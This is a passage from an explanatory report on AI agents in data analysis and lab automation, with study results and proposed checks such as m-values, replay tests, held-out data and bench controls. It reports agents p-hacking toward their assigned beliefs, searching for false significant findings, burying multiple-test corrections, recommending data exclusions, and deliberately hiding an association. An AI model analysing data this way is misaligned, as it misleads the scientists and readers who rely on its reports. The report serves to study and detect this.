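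The search need not be deliberate, and it may involve only one test. An agent might plot the data, notice that the drug seems to work at the middle dose, and test only that dose. It would have run a different test if the plot had looked different, so the p-value is still too small. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives a simple example in which an agent chooses between two analyses. The agent picks the first with a probability of one minus that analysis's p-value, so it is more likely to pick it when the p-value is low. If there is no real effect, the first analysis is significant in 9.75% of the cases where the agent reports it, instead of 5%.

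The time analysis takes used to limit this kind of search. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which is about studies of how agents behave, argues that the risk is greatest when another attempt costs little and many versions of the study are defensible. Data analysis by agents meets both conditions. In the study described next, an agent fitted 100 statistical models in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

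### Opposite beliefs, same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether an agent's prior belief would change its findings on four questions that human researchers disagree about.

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | Surveys of about 152,000 people in 46 countries | It lowers support, or it may raise it |
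| Does coffee affect health? | A US health survey of adults | It harms health, or it improves it |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | A survey of about 51,000 US high school students | It does harm, or the effect isn't real |
| Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 people who gave gut samples | It does, or the effect isn't real |

Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received a short paragraph stating one of the beliefs, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Miao and colleagues did not tell any agent to p-hack or to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. With 20 agents for each belief, this produced 160 reports.

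On all four questions, agents with opposite beliefs reported different results. Agents that thought immigration undermines the welfare state tended to find that it does, while agents that favoured immigration tended to find that it raises support for it. In the gut data, believers reported stronger links between bacteria and body mass index than sceptics did.

For immigration, the agents could be compared with people, because 42 research teams with known views had analysed the same surveys. The gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between the two groups of people. The gap in statistical significance was much larger for the agents, at 5.7 on the z scale (the estimate divided by its standard error) against 0.6 for people. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the paper's own figure shows a gap of about 4.2, which is still seven times the human gap.

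Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years so that there was no effect to find. The two groups still reported opposing effects, and the gap between them was 40% as large as in the real data.

Readers of the final reports would have had trouble noticing. An AI reviewer running on a different model looked for errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Its pass rates didn't differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Three people with PhD-level statistical training also judged each report in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 (78%).

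These pass rates are weak evidence that the analyses were good. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). Two reviewers passing reports at random at these rates would agree on 60% to 70% of them. Another agent had repaired statistical errors before the review. Even perfect reviewers would have struggled to detect the selection, because they saw a summary of one model and nothing about the other 99.

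### Exploration and selection

Miao and colleagues logged every model, so they could trace where the bias came from. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap then widened round by round as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next (exploration), and widened again when each agent chose its final model (selection). Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the bias on all four questions.

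In their notes, two agents with opposite views on immigration both reported a weak negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper, but questioning a result only when it is unwelcome creates bias.

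The choice of measure had a similar effect. Researchers can measure immigration by how many foreign-born people live in a country or by how many arrive. Models that used arrivals were much more likely to give a positive result. The odds of using arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect a stated belief would have in ordinary use. The agent's instructions were to recall its perspective on the question at the start of every round, and to keep varying the outcome, sample, controls and method. A scientist who mentioned an opinion once and asked for a single analysis would give the agent far less opportunity to act on that opinion.

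### What newer models do

The effect of stated beliefs may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts and slightly corrected data. They got much the same result on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. On Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its assigned belief.

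These newer models still searched for significant results when asked for a finding. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of the 18 outcomes measured. Each trial had 2,000 participants. They invited the agent to explore the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would give a significant result in about 5% of the trials.

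| Agent | Trials with a significant finding, all of them false |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each once would give a 60% chance of at least one false positive. GPT-6-Luna probably reached 98% by also varying the subgroups, control variables and other details that the instructions left open. It also reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets that used data from three published studies but had shuffled or made-up treatment labels.

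A significant result from an agent used in this way provides almost no evidence of a real effect. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect to the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result 100% of the time, compared with 98% when there was no effect. Such a result therefore multiplies the odds that the effect is real by only about 1.02, compared with 16 for a significant result from a single planned test with 80% power.

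Explicitly encouraging agents to p-hack has had mixed effects. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses with four older models on three datasets. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under instructions that encouraged p-hacking than under the most sceptical instructions. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

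*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that estimates shifted much less when it told two newer agents to choose whichever defensible result best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's share hardly changed. The instruction mainly affected Claude Code's stated verdict. A reader can catch this more easily than a biased search, because the numbers in the report don't support the conclusion.

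### The m-value

A p-value allows for chance in the data but treats the analysis as fixed. Miao and colleagues propose a companion measure, the m-value, which keeps the data fixed and compares the reported result with the results of other acceptable analyses:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of acceptable analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

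Suppose an agent reports that a drug raises debris uptake, and other agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of the same data. Six of them show a rise at least as large as the reported one. The share is 6/200, or 0.03, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.06. As in a two-sided p-value, the doubling accounts for results that are unusual in either direction. If researchers chose at random which acceptable analysis to report, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

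Miao and colleagues build the comparison set by running agents with opposing and neutral beliefs, recording every model the agents fit, and then discarding those that fail review. For immigration, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, but the middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The spread between analyses was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method mattered more than sampling error.

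They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. Of these m-values, 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random picks. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human teams' had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Selective reporting would explain this, but so would human teams using good methods that the agents rarely tried, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never produced.

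An m-value measures how typical a result is, not whether it is true. If most analysts treat cells from one donor as independent, as OpenScientist did, the few who handle the donors correctly will get unusual results and low m-values. If a drug brightens the beads only by adding acid, the claim that it raises uptake will be false despite its high m-value.

The m-value also depends on which analyses are in the comparison set. Suppose someone adds 100 analyses by agents that strongly believe in the drug, and 24 of them show a rise at least as large as the reported one. The share becomes 30/300 and the m-value rises from 0.06 to 0.20, even though the data and the reported analysis are the same. Chance affects the m-value too. With only 200 analyses, an m-value of 0.06 is compatible with a true value between about 0.02 and 0.13, and the range is wider if many of the analyses come from the same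 few agents.

A reasonable m-value doesn't rule out p-hacking either. In a separate test on the immigration data, Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for its most compelling finding. The agent tried six measures of welfare support and, after seeing the results, led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.012). The m-value was still an unremarkable 0.23, because many other analyses gave results at least as negative.

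### Vitamin D and depression

Two agents with opposite goals can produce conflicting headlines from one dataset. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey data and required both to use defensible methods. They told Agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B to find no correlation.

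| | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Agent B | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

Fa and Culjak gave Agent B's result per 1 nmol/L, so the table shows it multiplied by ten to match Agent A's units. The two results are compatible. Agent B's interval is more than twice as wide as Agent A's and includes Agent A's estimate, so Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that Agent A found. That effect is also tiny, since people with 50 nmol/L more vitamin D would score about 0.2 points lower on average on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27.

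The demonstration has only one run per goal, so it can't show how often agents succeed at this. But it shows that an agent can hide an association as well as manufacture one. A drug company that wanted to find no side effects could ask for an analysis with a small sample and many control variables, and each choice might look cautious.

### Statistical skill is a separate problem

An agent that isn't searching for significance may still choose the wrong test. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes a lack of skill, such as using a poor method, from a lack of integrity, such as p-hacking.

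*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, which measures an agent's skill at hypothesis testing. It has 425 tasks in economics, biology and medicine, 203 classed as easy and 222 as hard. In each task, the agent gets a question and a dataset, chooses a test, and reports a p-value and a conclusion. The answer key comes from rerunning an expert's analysis. A strict score also requires the p-value to be close to the expert's. For example, if the expert's p-value is 0.03, an answer between about 0.008 and 0.05 counts.

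| Model | Easy, right conclusion | Easy, strict | Hard, right conclusion | Hard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Fisher-R1 is a small open model that the same group trained for this work. The scores on hard tasks are poor, since a coin flip would reach the right conclusion half the time, although answers that the scoring software could not read also count as wrong. These models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do much better. Gunsilius and colleagues had two strong AI models check nearly 3,000 analyses by GPT-6-Luna on a different problem, and the checkers judged 99.5% of them methodologically sound.

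In one P-Bench task on cancer genetics, GPT-5.4 had to determine whether tumours with more mutations contain a higher or lower proportion of cancer cells. A few extreme data points created a strong apparent link. GPT-5.4 identified them but still used a linear regression, which is sensitive to extreme values, and reported a highly significant result. A rank-based test showed no significant link.

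The strict scores may be somewhat harsh, because they treat the expert's analysis as the only right one. The forking-paths study showed that a different defensible specification can give a quite different p-value. P-Bench also tests one hypothesis at a time and doesn't cover correction for multiple tests. A model could score 100% on it and still p-hack, and its results might be more convincing because every analysis it tried would be sound.

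### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data, as replicators should. There is good evidence that fixing the analysis in advance would reduce false positives from agents. Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs behind the agents' findings and ran them on thousands of new simulated trials in which there was no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. The agents had therefore written valid tests, and the false positives came from choosing between them after seeing the results.

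Preregistration is a weak safeguard here because agents mostly analyse data that already exist. Someone can run every analysis in an afternoon, pick the best one, and preregister it the next morning, and the date stamp won't show that they had already seen the results.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses a version of this problem. Researchers who use a language model to take measurements, such as judging from food diaries whether people ate less, can reword the prompt until they get the answer they want. The paper proposes that they publish the prompt and then run it on the next suitable model to be released. In tests on 20 models, about 73% of the settings that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next. When Thomas and colleagues preregistered their own experiment, six of seven such settings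 failed to produce the effect on the new model. They set a low threshold for a false effect, a shift of three percentage points, which was too small to be statistically significant in the food-diary task.

The principle of preregistration is to confirm a finding on data that did not exist when the researcher wrote the plan. This is easier in a wet lab than in most data analysis, because a new plate of cells does not exist until someone grows it. An agent that directs a robot could post its analysis code before the run starts with almost no extra effort. Preregistering the whole programme is harder in a closed loop, where each result determines the next experiment. It would be simpler to let the agent explore freely and then preregister one final experiment to confirm what it found.

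### Correction for multiple tests

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the chance of at least one false positive returns to about 5%. When the tests are correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary, so it misses more real effects.

Correction for multiple testing works best when the list of tests is fixed in advance. In a screen of 20,000 genes, the list is obvious, and a gene deserves attention if its p-value is below 0.0000025, which is 0.05 divided by 20,000. An agent's search has no fixed list. Agents count the analyses they ran, but the correct count would also include the ones they would have run if the data had looked different.

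Gunsilius and colleagues show how arbitrary the count of tests can be. They gave GPT-6.1-Sol the data from a well-known study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants. The agent ran 26 specifications and corrected for them, which raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When they reran the agent on random subsets of the restaurants, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests. The corrected p-value would have been about 0.16 with 6 tests and 1 with 194.

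Agents also tend to put the correction where few people will see it. In the simulated trials with no effect, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol corrected nearly all of their significant findings somewhere in the report, while GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. But agents never submitted a corrected p-value as their main result, and they gave the corrected figure in the opening of the report for at most a quarter of the significant findings.

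### Replaying the agent

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure directly whether an agent selects analyses because their results look significant. They draw random subsets of the data, run the agent's chosen analysis on each, and sort the subsets by whether the result looks at least as strong as the original. Then they start the agent afresh on each subset and record whether it chooses the same analysis. If it chooses that analysis more often on the subsets where the result looks strong, it is selecting on significance.

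The method corrects a p-value by multiplying it by a selection factor. This factor is the rate at which the agent picks the analysis when the result looks strong, divided by the rate at which it picks the analysis overall. For GPT-6-Luna's finding on immigration, the factor was 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, but the finding remained significant. In the simulated trials with no effect, the method cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

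The replay test misses more real effects than a test specified in advance. For a modest real effect, the test specified in advance reached significance in 79% of trials and the replay test in 49%. For a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. Checking one finding also takes hundreds of agent runs. In 19 of the 99 trials with no effect in the largest test, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method could not give an estimate. The method also covers only the agent's choices. If a person reads the first result and asks the agent to try again without the outliers, replaying the final prompt will not reproduce that decision.

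### Held-out data

An easier method is to hide half of the data from the agent. The agent explores the other half freely and chooses a single analysis, which someone else then runs once on the hidden half. The p-value from that run is valid however much the agent searched, because the search didn't use the hidden data.

The drawback is a smaller sample. An effect that a planned test would detect 80% of the time in the full data has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance in half of it. The replay test had a similar detection rate but needed hundreds of extra runs.

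In biology, the split has to be by donor or by independent culture. If cells from one donor are in both halves, a quirk of that donor will appear to replicate. Splitting is often impractical for small experiments. With eight donors, four would be left for the confirmation, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The agent must also have no access to the held-out file, and nobody should use the file twice, because an agent that tries another analysis on the same held-out half after the first one fails is searching again.

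### New experiments

Held-out data come from the same experiment, so they share its faults, such as a bad plate layout. A new experiment can correct these faults and also removes the effects of p-hacking. If the first result came purely from searching, a fixed analysis of new samples has a 2.5% chance of giving a significant result in the same direction.

Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that keeps reanalysing one dataset mostly adds plausible explanations, unlike an agent testing software. In their view, only an experiment designed to distinguish between those explanations can eliminate any of them. They conclude that an agent's findings should count as hypotheses until an experiment has confirmed them.

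This is a sensible default for biology, though perhaps a little too strict. Evidence from existing data varies in strength, and a claim that passes a test fixed in advance on another group's samples is much better supported than one tested only on its original dataset. For some questions, such as whether a chemical causes cancer in people over decades, nobody can run the ideal experiment.

Where an experiment isn't yet possible, Fa and Culjak want every claim to come with a serious attempt to refute it. An agent framework called POPPER already automates such attempts using existing databases. Scientists used to have a good reason to skip this work, because it took time they could spend on the next paper. But if an agent can produce an analysis for a few dollars, it can also try to refute it for a similar amount.

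### Easier to do, and easier to detect

A search for significance can be easier to detect when an agent does it, because the agent's trace contains every specification it tried. When a human scientist tries 30 specifications and publishes one, the other 29 usually leave no record. Miao and colleagues could separate exploration from selection only because they had logged every model.

Traces also allow a direct test for p-hacking. In the fast-food study, GPT-6-Luna had to choose how to measure employment and whether to adjust for restaurant chain. Gunsilius and colleagues recalculated each replayed result under the alternatives. The agents chose a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. They also had a sensible default, which they used 39% of the time when another option gave a more significant result, so significance only partly explains their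 choices.

Some agents disclose, without being asked, how many results they examined. On the same data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that it had looked at about 30 results and would not lead with the smallest p-value, because that would overstate the evidence. The replay test found no sign of selection in its choice. But the same model reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so careful reporting on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

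Reading an agent's full transcript helps a reviewer catch some p-hacking, but not all of it. In Bertran and colleagues' study, an AI auditor that read whole transcripts rejected 57% of the analyses produced under the strongest encouragement to p-hack, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. Among the analyses it accepted, those from the encouraged agents still supported the hypothesis more often. The auditor checked whether each analysis was valid, and many p-hacked analyses are. Bertran and colleagues therefore want papers to disclose the prompts as well as the code, and to show the results of many specifications instead of one.

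Meta uses an agent to help staff analyse tests of new product features. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report that the agent recommended p-hacking in a number of sessions, for example by removing days with unfavourable readings. Fixed, tested code had calculated every number correctly, so the problem was the selection of data. They also note that the wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses to p-hack. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods and for exclusions made after someone has seen the results. Launch decisions are supposed to rest on measures and success criteria fixed before the test began.

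Meta can do this because it runs the agent on its own systems and has every session. A journal reader has only what the researchers choose to submit. Someone who ran an agent ten times could submit a complete, accurate log of the best run and delete the other nine. To prevent this, whoever operates the agent would have to supply the logs of every run on the dataset.

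## What goes wrong at the bench, and which checks catch it?

A complete log of an agent's analyses doesn't help if the data were wrong from the start. If a robot puts too many beads in the drug wells, the cytometer will measure those wells accurately, the file will look normal, and an agent that analyzes the data honestly will report an effect that the drug doesn't have. Biologists catch such errors with controls, calibration and careful plate layouts, nearly all of which predate AI agents. Most of the evidence on how agents handle these errors comes from physical experiments with food dye or short strands of DNA. Some comes from simulated robots, and very little involves living cells.

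### Six failures and their checks

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists drift, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous protocols among the problems that can invalidate a sound experimental plan. The table adds wrong volumes and position effects, and illustrates all six problems with the debris-uptake experiment, in which retinal cells swallow glowing beads.

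| Failure | False result it could cause | Main check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong volume | Drug wells get extra beads and glow more | Calibration: dispense water or dye and measure the amount | Errors with liquids that are thicker than water |
| Contamination | Traces of drug reach the solvent wells and hide a real effect | Blanks and negative controls | A splash into a single well |
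| Swapped samples | Drug and solvent trade places, so the effect reverses | Barcodes, and identity tests on the cells and the drug | A swap after the test |
| Position on the plate | Wells at the edge dry out and behave differently | Randomised layout | Chance imbalance in a small experiment |
| Instrument drift | The cytometer's readings fall, so the wells it measures last look dim | Standard beads of known brightness, measured throughout the run | A brief fault between two measurements of the standard |
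| Ambiguous protocol | "Rinse the cells" leaves loose beads in some wells | A protocol with a number for every step, and a positive control | A wrong instruction that everyone follows exactly |

Some contamination affects the whole plate. Mycoplasma, a group of very small bacteria, can live in a flask of cells for months without clouding the liquid, and they change how the cells behave. They would be in both the drug wells and the solvent wells, so comparing the two would not reveal them. Laboratories have to test the culture separately for the bacteria's DNA.

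A robot can swap all 96 samples on a plate by putting it into the reader the wrong way round, which records the top left well as the bottom right one. If the drug is in the left half and the solvent in the right, a drug that raises uptake will seem to reduce it by the same amount. Placing the controls in an asymmetric pattern exposes the error immediately. A DNA test of the cells would not detect it, because both halves contain the same cells.

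The effect of a well's position on the plate is easy to underestimate. A 96-well plate has 36 wells on its edge, and if one of them loses 10% of its liquid to evaporation, everything dissolved in it becomes about 11% more concentrated. Randomising the layout doesn't prevent this, but it stops the error from always favouring the same group. In a small experiment, a random layout can still favour one group by chance. If four of eight wells are on the edge and four wells chosen at random get the drug, exactly two of the drug wells will be on the edge only about half the time (36 of 70 ways). It is better to give each treatment two edge wells and two inner wells, chosen at random.

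Drift builds up slowly. If a lamp loses 1% of its brightness with each plate, the thirtieth plate will read about 25% lower than the first. A laboratory that measured all its solvent plates before its drug plates would see a large drug effect that doesn't exist. Alternating solvent and drug plates, and measuring the first plate again at the end, would expose the problem.

Repeat measurements catch random errors, such as a bubble in one tip, but not errors that recur on every run.

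### The Z-prime score

Laboratories that test many drugs often calculate a Z-prime score for each plate, which measures how clearly the assay separates its positive controls from its negative controls:

Z-prime = 1 − 3 × (standard deviation of positive controls + standard deviation of negative controls) / (difference between their means)

Suppose the positive controls have a mean brightness of 100 and the negative controls a mean of 20, both with a standard deviation of 5. The score is 1 − 3 × (5 + 5)/80, or 0.625. It measures the gap between 35 (three standard deviations above the negative mean) and 85 (three below the positive mean) as a fraction of the distance between the means. By convention, a score of 0.5 or more is excellent. If both standard deviations were 15, the ranges within three standard deviations of each mean would overlap, and the score would be −0.125.

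This one score can reveal a dead reagent, a badly mixed plate or a failing instrument, and an agent can calculate it automatically before it looks at any drug's results. But it describes only the controls, so it would be just as high if somebody had loaded the wrong drug, or if the controls were all in one column and evaporation had distorted the rest of the plate. It also can't reveal that acid is making the beads glow.

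A high score also doesn't mean that the assay can detect a weak drug. A very strong positive control can raise the score even if the assay is poor at detecting the effects that matter. In the example, raising brightness from 20 to 30 would be a 50% improvement. But if the laboratory counts a well as a hit only when it reads above 35, and drug wells vary as much as the controls, a single well with this drug would count as a hit only 16% of the time.

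Scores from a few wells are also unreliable. With four wells per control, a measured standard deviation of 5 could come from a true value anywhere from about 3 to 19. At the top of that range, the positive and negative controls would overlap.

### How VERID checks a robot's work

Google has built software called VERID that sits between an agent and a laboratory robot to catch some of these errors as the agent runs an experiment (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*).

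1. VERID maintains a digital model of the bench, which records where each plate is, how much liquid each well should contain, what the liquid is, and how many clean pipette tips remain.
2. The agent queries this model before planning, for example to find out the height of the liquid in a particular well.
3. The agent writes a short program for one stage of the experiment. VERID copies the model and runs the program on the copy, skipping over the waiting times. It rejects steps such as drawing from an empty well, overfilling a well or pipetting into a plate with its lid on.
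4. When the agent sends an approved program to the robot, VERID checks it again against the current model, because the bench may have changed since the first check.
5. During the run, VERID saves copies of the model, video from above and from the side, instrument readings, and a log that links each line of the program to the robot's movements. They all share one clock, so a person can find the video of any step.

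Delley and colleagues tested VERID with food dye and water, which are cheap and make the correct result clear. In the first test, an agent had to dilute four dyes in a row of wells, halving the concentration at each step. For three of the dyes, the concentration fell only 1.4- to 1.5-fold per step. Over ten steps, a 1.45-fold dilution dilutes a sample 41 times instead of 1,024, so a biologist testing a drug this way would think the last well held 25 times less drug than it did, and would greatly overestimate the drug's potency.

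The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A person watched the side-view video and found two causes. The robot was pipetting at the bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled, so it carried about 70% of the dye forward instead of 50%. Some tips were also pressed against the well floor, which partly blocked them. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed the mixing, the dilution improved to between 1.92- and 1.99-fold.

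The second test shows how a safety check can lead to a measurement error. The agent planned to mix a trough of dye with all eight of the robot's pipettes. VERID rejected the plan because the eight tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent mixed with seven tips instead, which passed the check and avoided a collision. Afterwards, readings from the eighth pipette were 28% to 47% lower than those from the others, so the pipette appeared faulty.

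The eighth pipette had delivered the right amount of dye, while the other seven had delivered about 41% too much. Mixing had coated the insides of their tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells. The agent worked this out by mixing again with the first pipette left out instead of the eighth. The first pipette's readings fell and the eighth's recovered, whereas the eighth's would have stayed low if it had been faulty.

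Delley and colleagues point out that repeating either experiment would have reproduced the error. VERID's simulation didn't predict either fault because it calculates volumes and distances but doesn't model dye sinking or clinging to plastic. The measurements showed that something was wrong, and the video and the swapped pipettes showed why.

### Checking a protocol before the robot moves

Other systems check an agent's instructions in advance. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose work must pass two reviews. A language model first reviews the scientific plan, including its controls. Fixed rules then check the robot code against the limits of 22 laboratory instruments. If the code breaks a rule, the agent must correct it before continuing.

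In simulated tests, 95.6% of BioProAgent's instructions complied with the physical rules, compared with 21.0% for ReAct, a common agent design that alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct had access to the same rule checker but often didn't use it, so BioProAgent's advantage came largely from making the check compulsory. In a separate test with planted errors, BioProAgent fixed 90% of cases and the comparison agents fixed none.

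Code can follow the rules and still have the wrong settings, though. The same language model, asked for the code without an agent, complied 99.6% of the time because it wrote simple, cautious instructions. But it got only 29% of settings such as volumes and times right. BioProAgent got 61% right, so about two in five of its settings were wrong even though almost all of its code followed the rules.

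In one of the paper's examples, a protocol called for spinning a sample at 25,000 times the force of gravity, but the centrifuge's limit was 15,000, so BioProAgent lowered the setting to that limit. This protects the centrifuge, but if the experiment needed the higher force to collect very small particles, they would stay in the liquid, and the agent might later report that the sample contained none. Stopping to ask for a different centrifuge would be safer.

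AutoLabs, a chemistry system, has been tested more directly on real equipment. R&D World reports that the system's developers tested 20 versions of the agent, ten times each, on five experiments that ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis on several plates. The robot's software accepted the final version's instructions for the first four experiments every time and had occasional problems with the fifth. The physical robot fully executed two of the five. AutoLabs also has a mechanism for correcting its own mistakes. However, the tests used only one instrument in one laboratory.

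In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) go beyond checking rules by simulating the robots' movements in three dimensions to find collisions and steps in the wrong order. They ran their DNA-copying protocol on real robots but checked their other protocol, a cell-staining method called Cell Painting, only by computer. They note that ordinary simulators catch errors in the code but physical failures persist. Plans written by language models also tend to leave out volumes, incubation times or the number of times to mix, so there is some ambiguity before the robot is involved.

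A simulation can't detect a fault that it doesn't represent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not model physical randomness. Most simulations would miss a clogged tip, an expired reagent or a flask of dying cells. They would also miss a mislabelled bottle. If a technician put water where the drug should be, a model like VERID's would list the drug there, and every later check would pass.

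A digital model can also stop matching the real bench. In *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026), the model of a home-built pipetting robot shows where the software told the robot to go. A webcam separately records where the robot went, so people can compare the two.

Cameras can do more of this checking. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) describes a robot system that uses images to judge whether the bench is ready before each step and whether the step worked. In 75 test cases, most models were better at judging the result than at judging whether it was safe to begin. Even a perfect model would miss errors that a camera can't see. For example, a clear liquid looks the same at the wrong concentration, so finding that error requires a control.

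### The binders that stuck to everything

Google's second paper, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), describes a false improvement that was exposed by controls. AI agents designed aptamers, which are short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a protein. One target was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. The agents designed about 1,000 strands per round, people did the bench work, and the agents used the results to plan the next round.

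To find out which strands bind, the researchers attach myoglobin to tiny magnetic beads, add the strands, and wash away whatever doesn't stick. They then sequence what is left and compare it with the starting mixture. A strand that has become at least twice as common looks like a binder.

The second round succeeded by that measure. The share of strands that had at least doubled rose from 6.5% to 12.4%, and 张 reports that the system at one point concluded it had found better molecules.

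However, the researchers had also tested every strand on control beads, which carried either no protein or other proteins, and many of the apparent binders stuck to those too. After a correction for sticking to bare beads, the success rate among new myoglobin designs was lower in the second round (3.7%) than in the first (10.2%). Strands that the agents had designed for other proteins bound to myoglobin more often (72 of 517, or 13.9%) than strands designed for myoglobin itself (17 of 183, or 9.3%, including some carried over from the first round), so the designs were generally sticky rather than recognising their target.

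An analysis agent found the cause from the raw sequencing counts, without human help. Of the strands that bound indiscriminately, 97% contained a G-quadruplex, a compact four-stranded fold that sticks to many surfaces. The agents had used this fold heavily in the second round because it had seemed to work in the first. For the third round, they switched most of the myoglobin designs to other shapes, and the corrected success rate rose to 33.5% (184 of 549).

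Cutts and colleagues summarise the episode with a specificity score, which fell from 75.0% to 19.1%, then rose to 72.4%. At the low point, 17 of the 89 strands that bound myoglobin had been designed for it, and the other 72 had been designed for other proteins. Adding more strands designed for other proteins to the mixture would lower the score even if the myoglobin designs stayed the same, so the fall and recovery in the corrected success rate is better evidence.

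Repeating the experiment would not have caught the problem, because stickiness is a real property of a strand and therefore replicates. Two people independently screened the third-round strands. Before any correction for bare beads, they agreed on which strands were enriched on myoglobin in about 90% of cases. Their measurements of sticking to bare beads also agreed fairly well, with correlations of about 0.75.

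A closed loop without these controls could have made things worse with every round. Cutts and colleagues describe a prediction model trained on early results from before the correction. It learned that strands rich in the DNA letter G were good binders, and its predictions on later rounds were worse than guessing.

The experiment also needed a check on its negative results. A strand that the manufacturer failed to make can't bind to anything, so it would look like a failed design. The researchers therefore sequenced the mixture before adding it to the beads. In one mixture, about 19% of the strands were missing, mostly because they folded back on themselves during manufacture. After the agents stopped designing such strands, 1.8% were missing.

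The third-round myoglobin binders look promising, but the evidence has a gap. The researchers included four published myoglobin aptamers as positive controls, and none bound. The agents attributed this to the salt in the liquid, the extra DNA at the ends of each strand and the use of beads. They may be right, but the published aptamers may not work, or the assay may miss some real binders. All four published aptamers for thrombin, a blood-clotting protein and the other main target, did bind. The researchers also retested eight thrombin designs one at a time, and six bound more strongly as the concentration rose. They have not yet retested the myoglobin designs this way, or checked whether those designs can distinguish myoglobin from the closely related haemoglobin.

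### Do agents choose experiments that could prove them wrong?

People had included the decisive controls in the aptamer experiment. An agent working alone would have to think of them itself and choose to run them instead of experiments more likely to give an exciting result.

Agents can sometimes do this. The agent that left out the first pipette instead of the eighth had found a test for which its two explanations predicted different readings. In the aptamer work, the system had concluded that a popular structure-prediction program was selecting for stickiness. It tested that conclusion in the third round by including 25 strands that the program rated highly. If the program were useful, at least some of them should have bound to myoglobin. None did, whereas about 20% of the whole third-round library bound.

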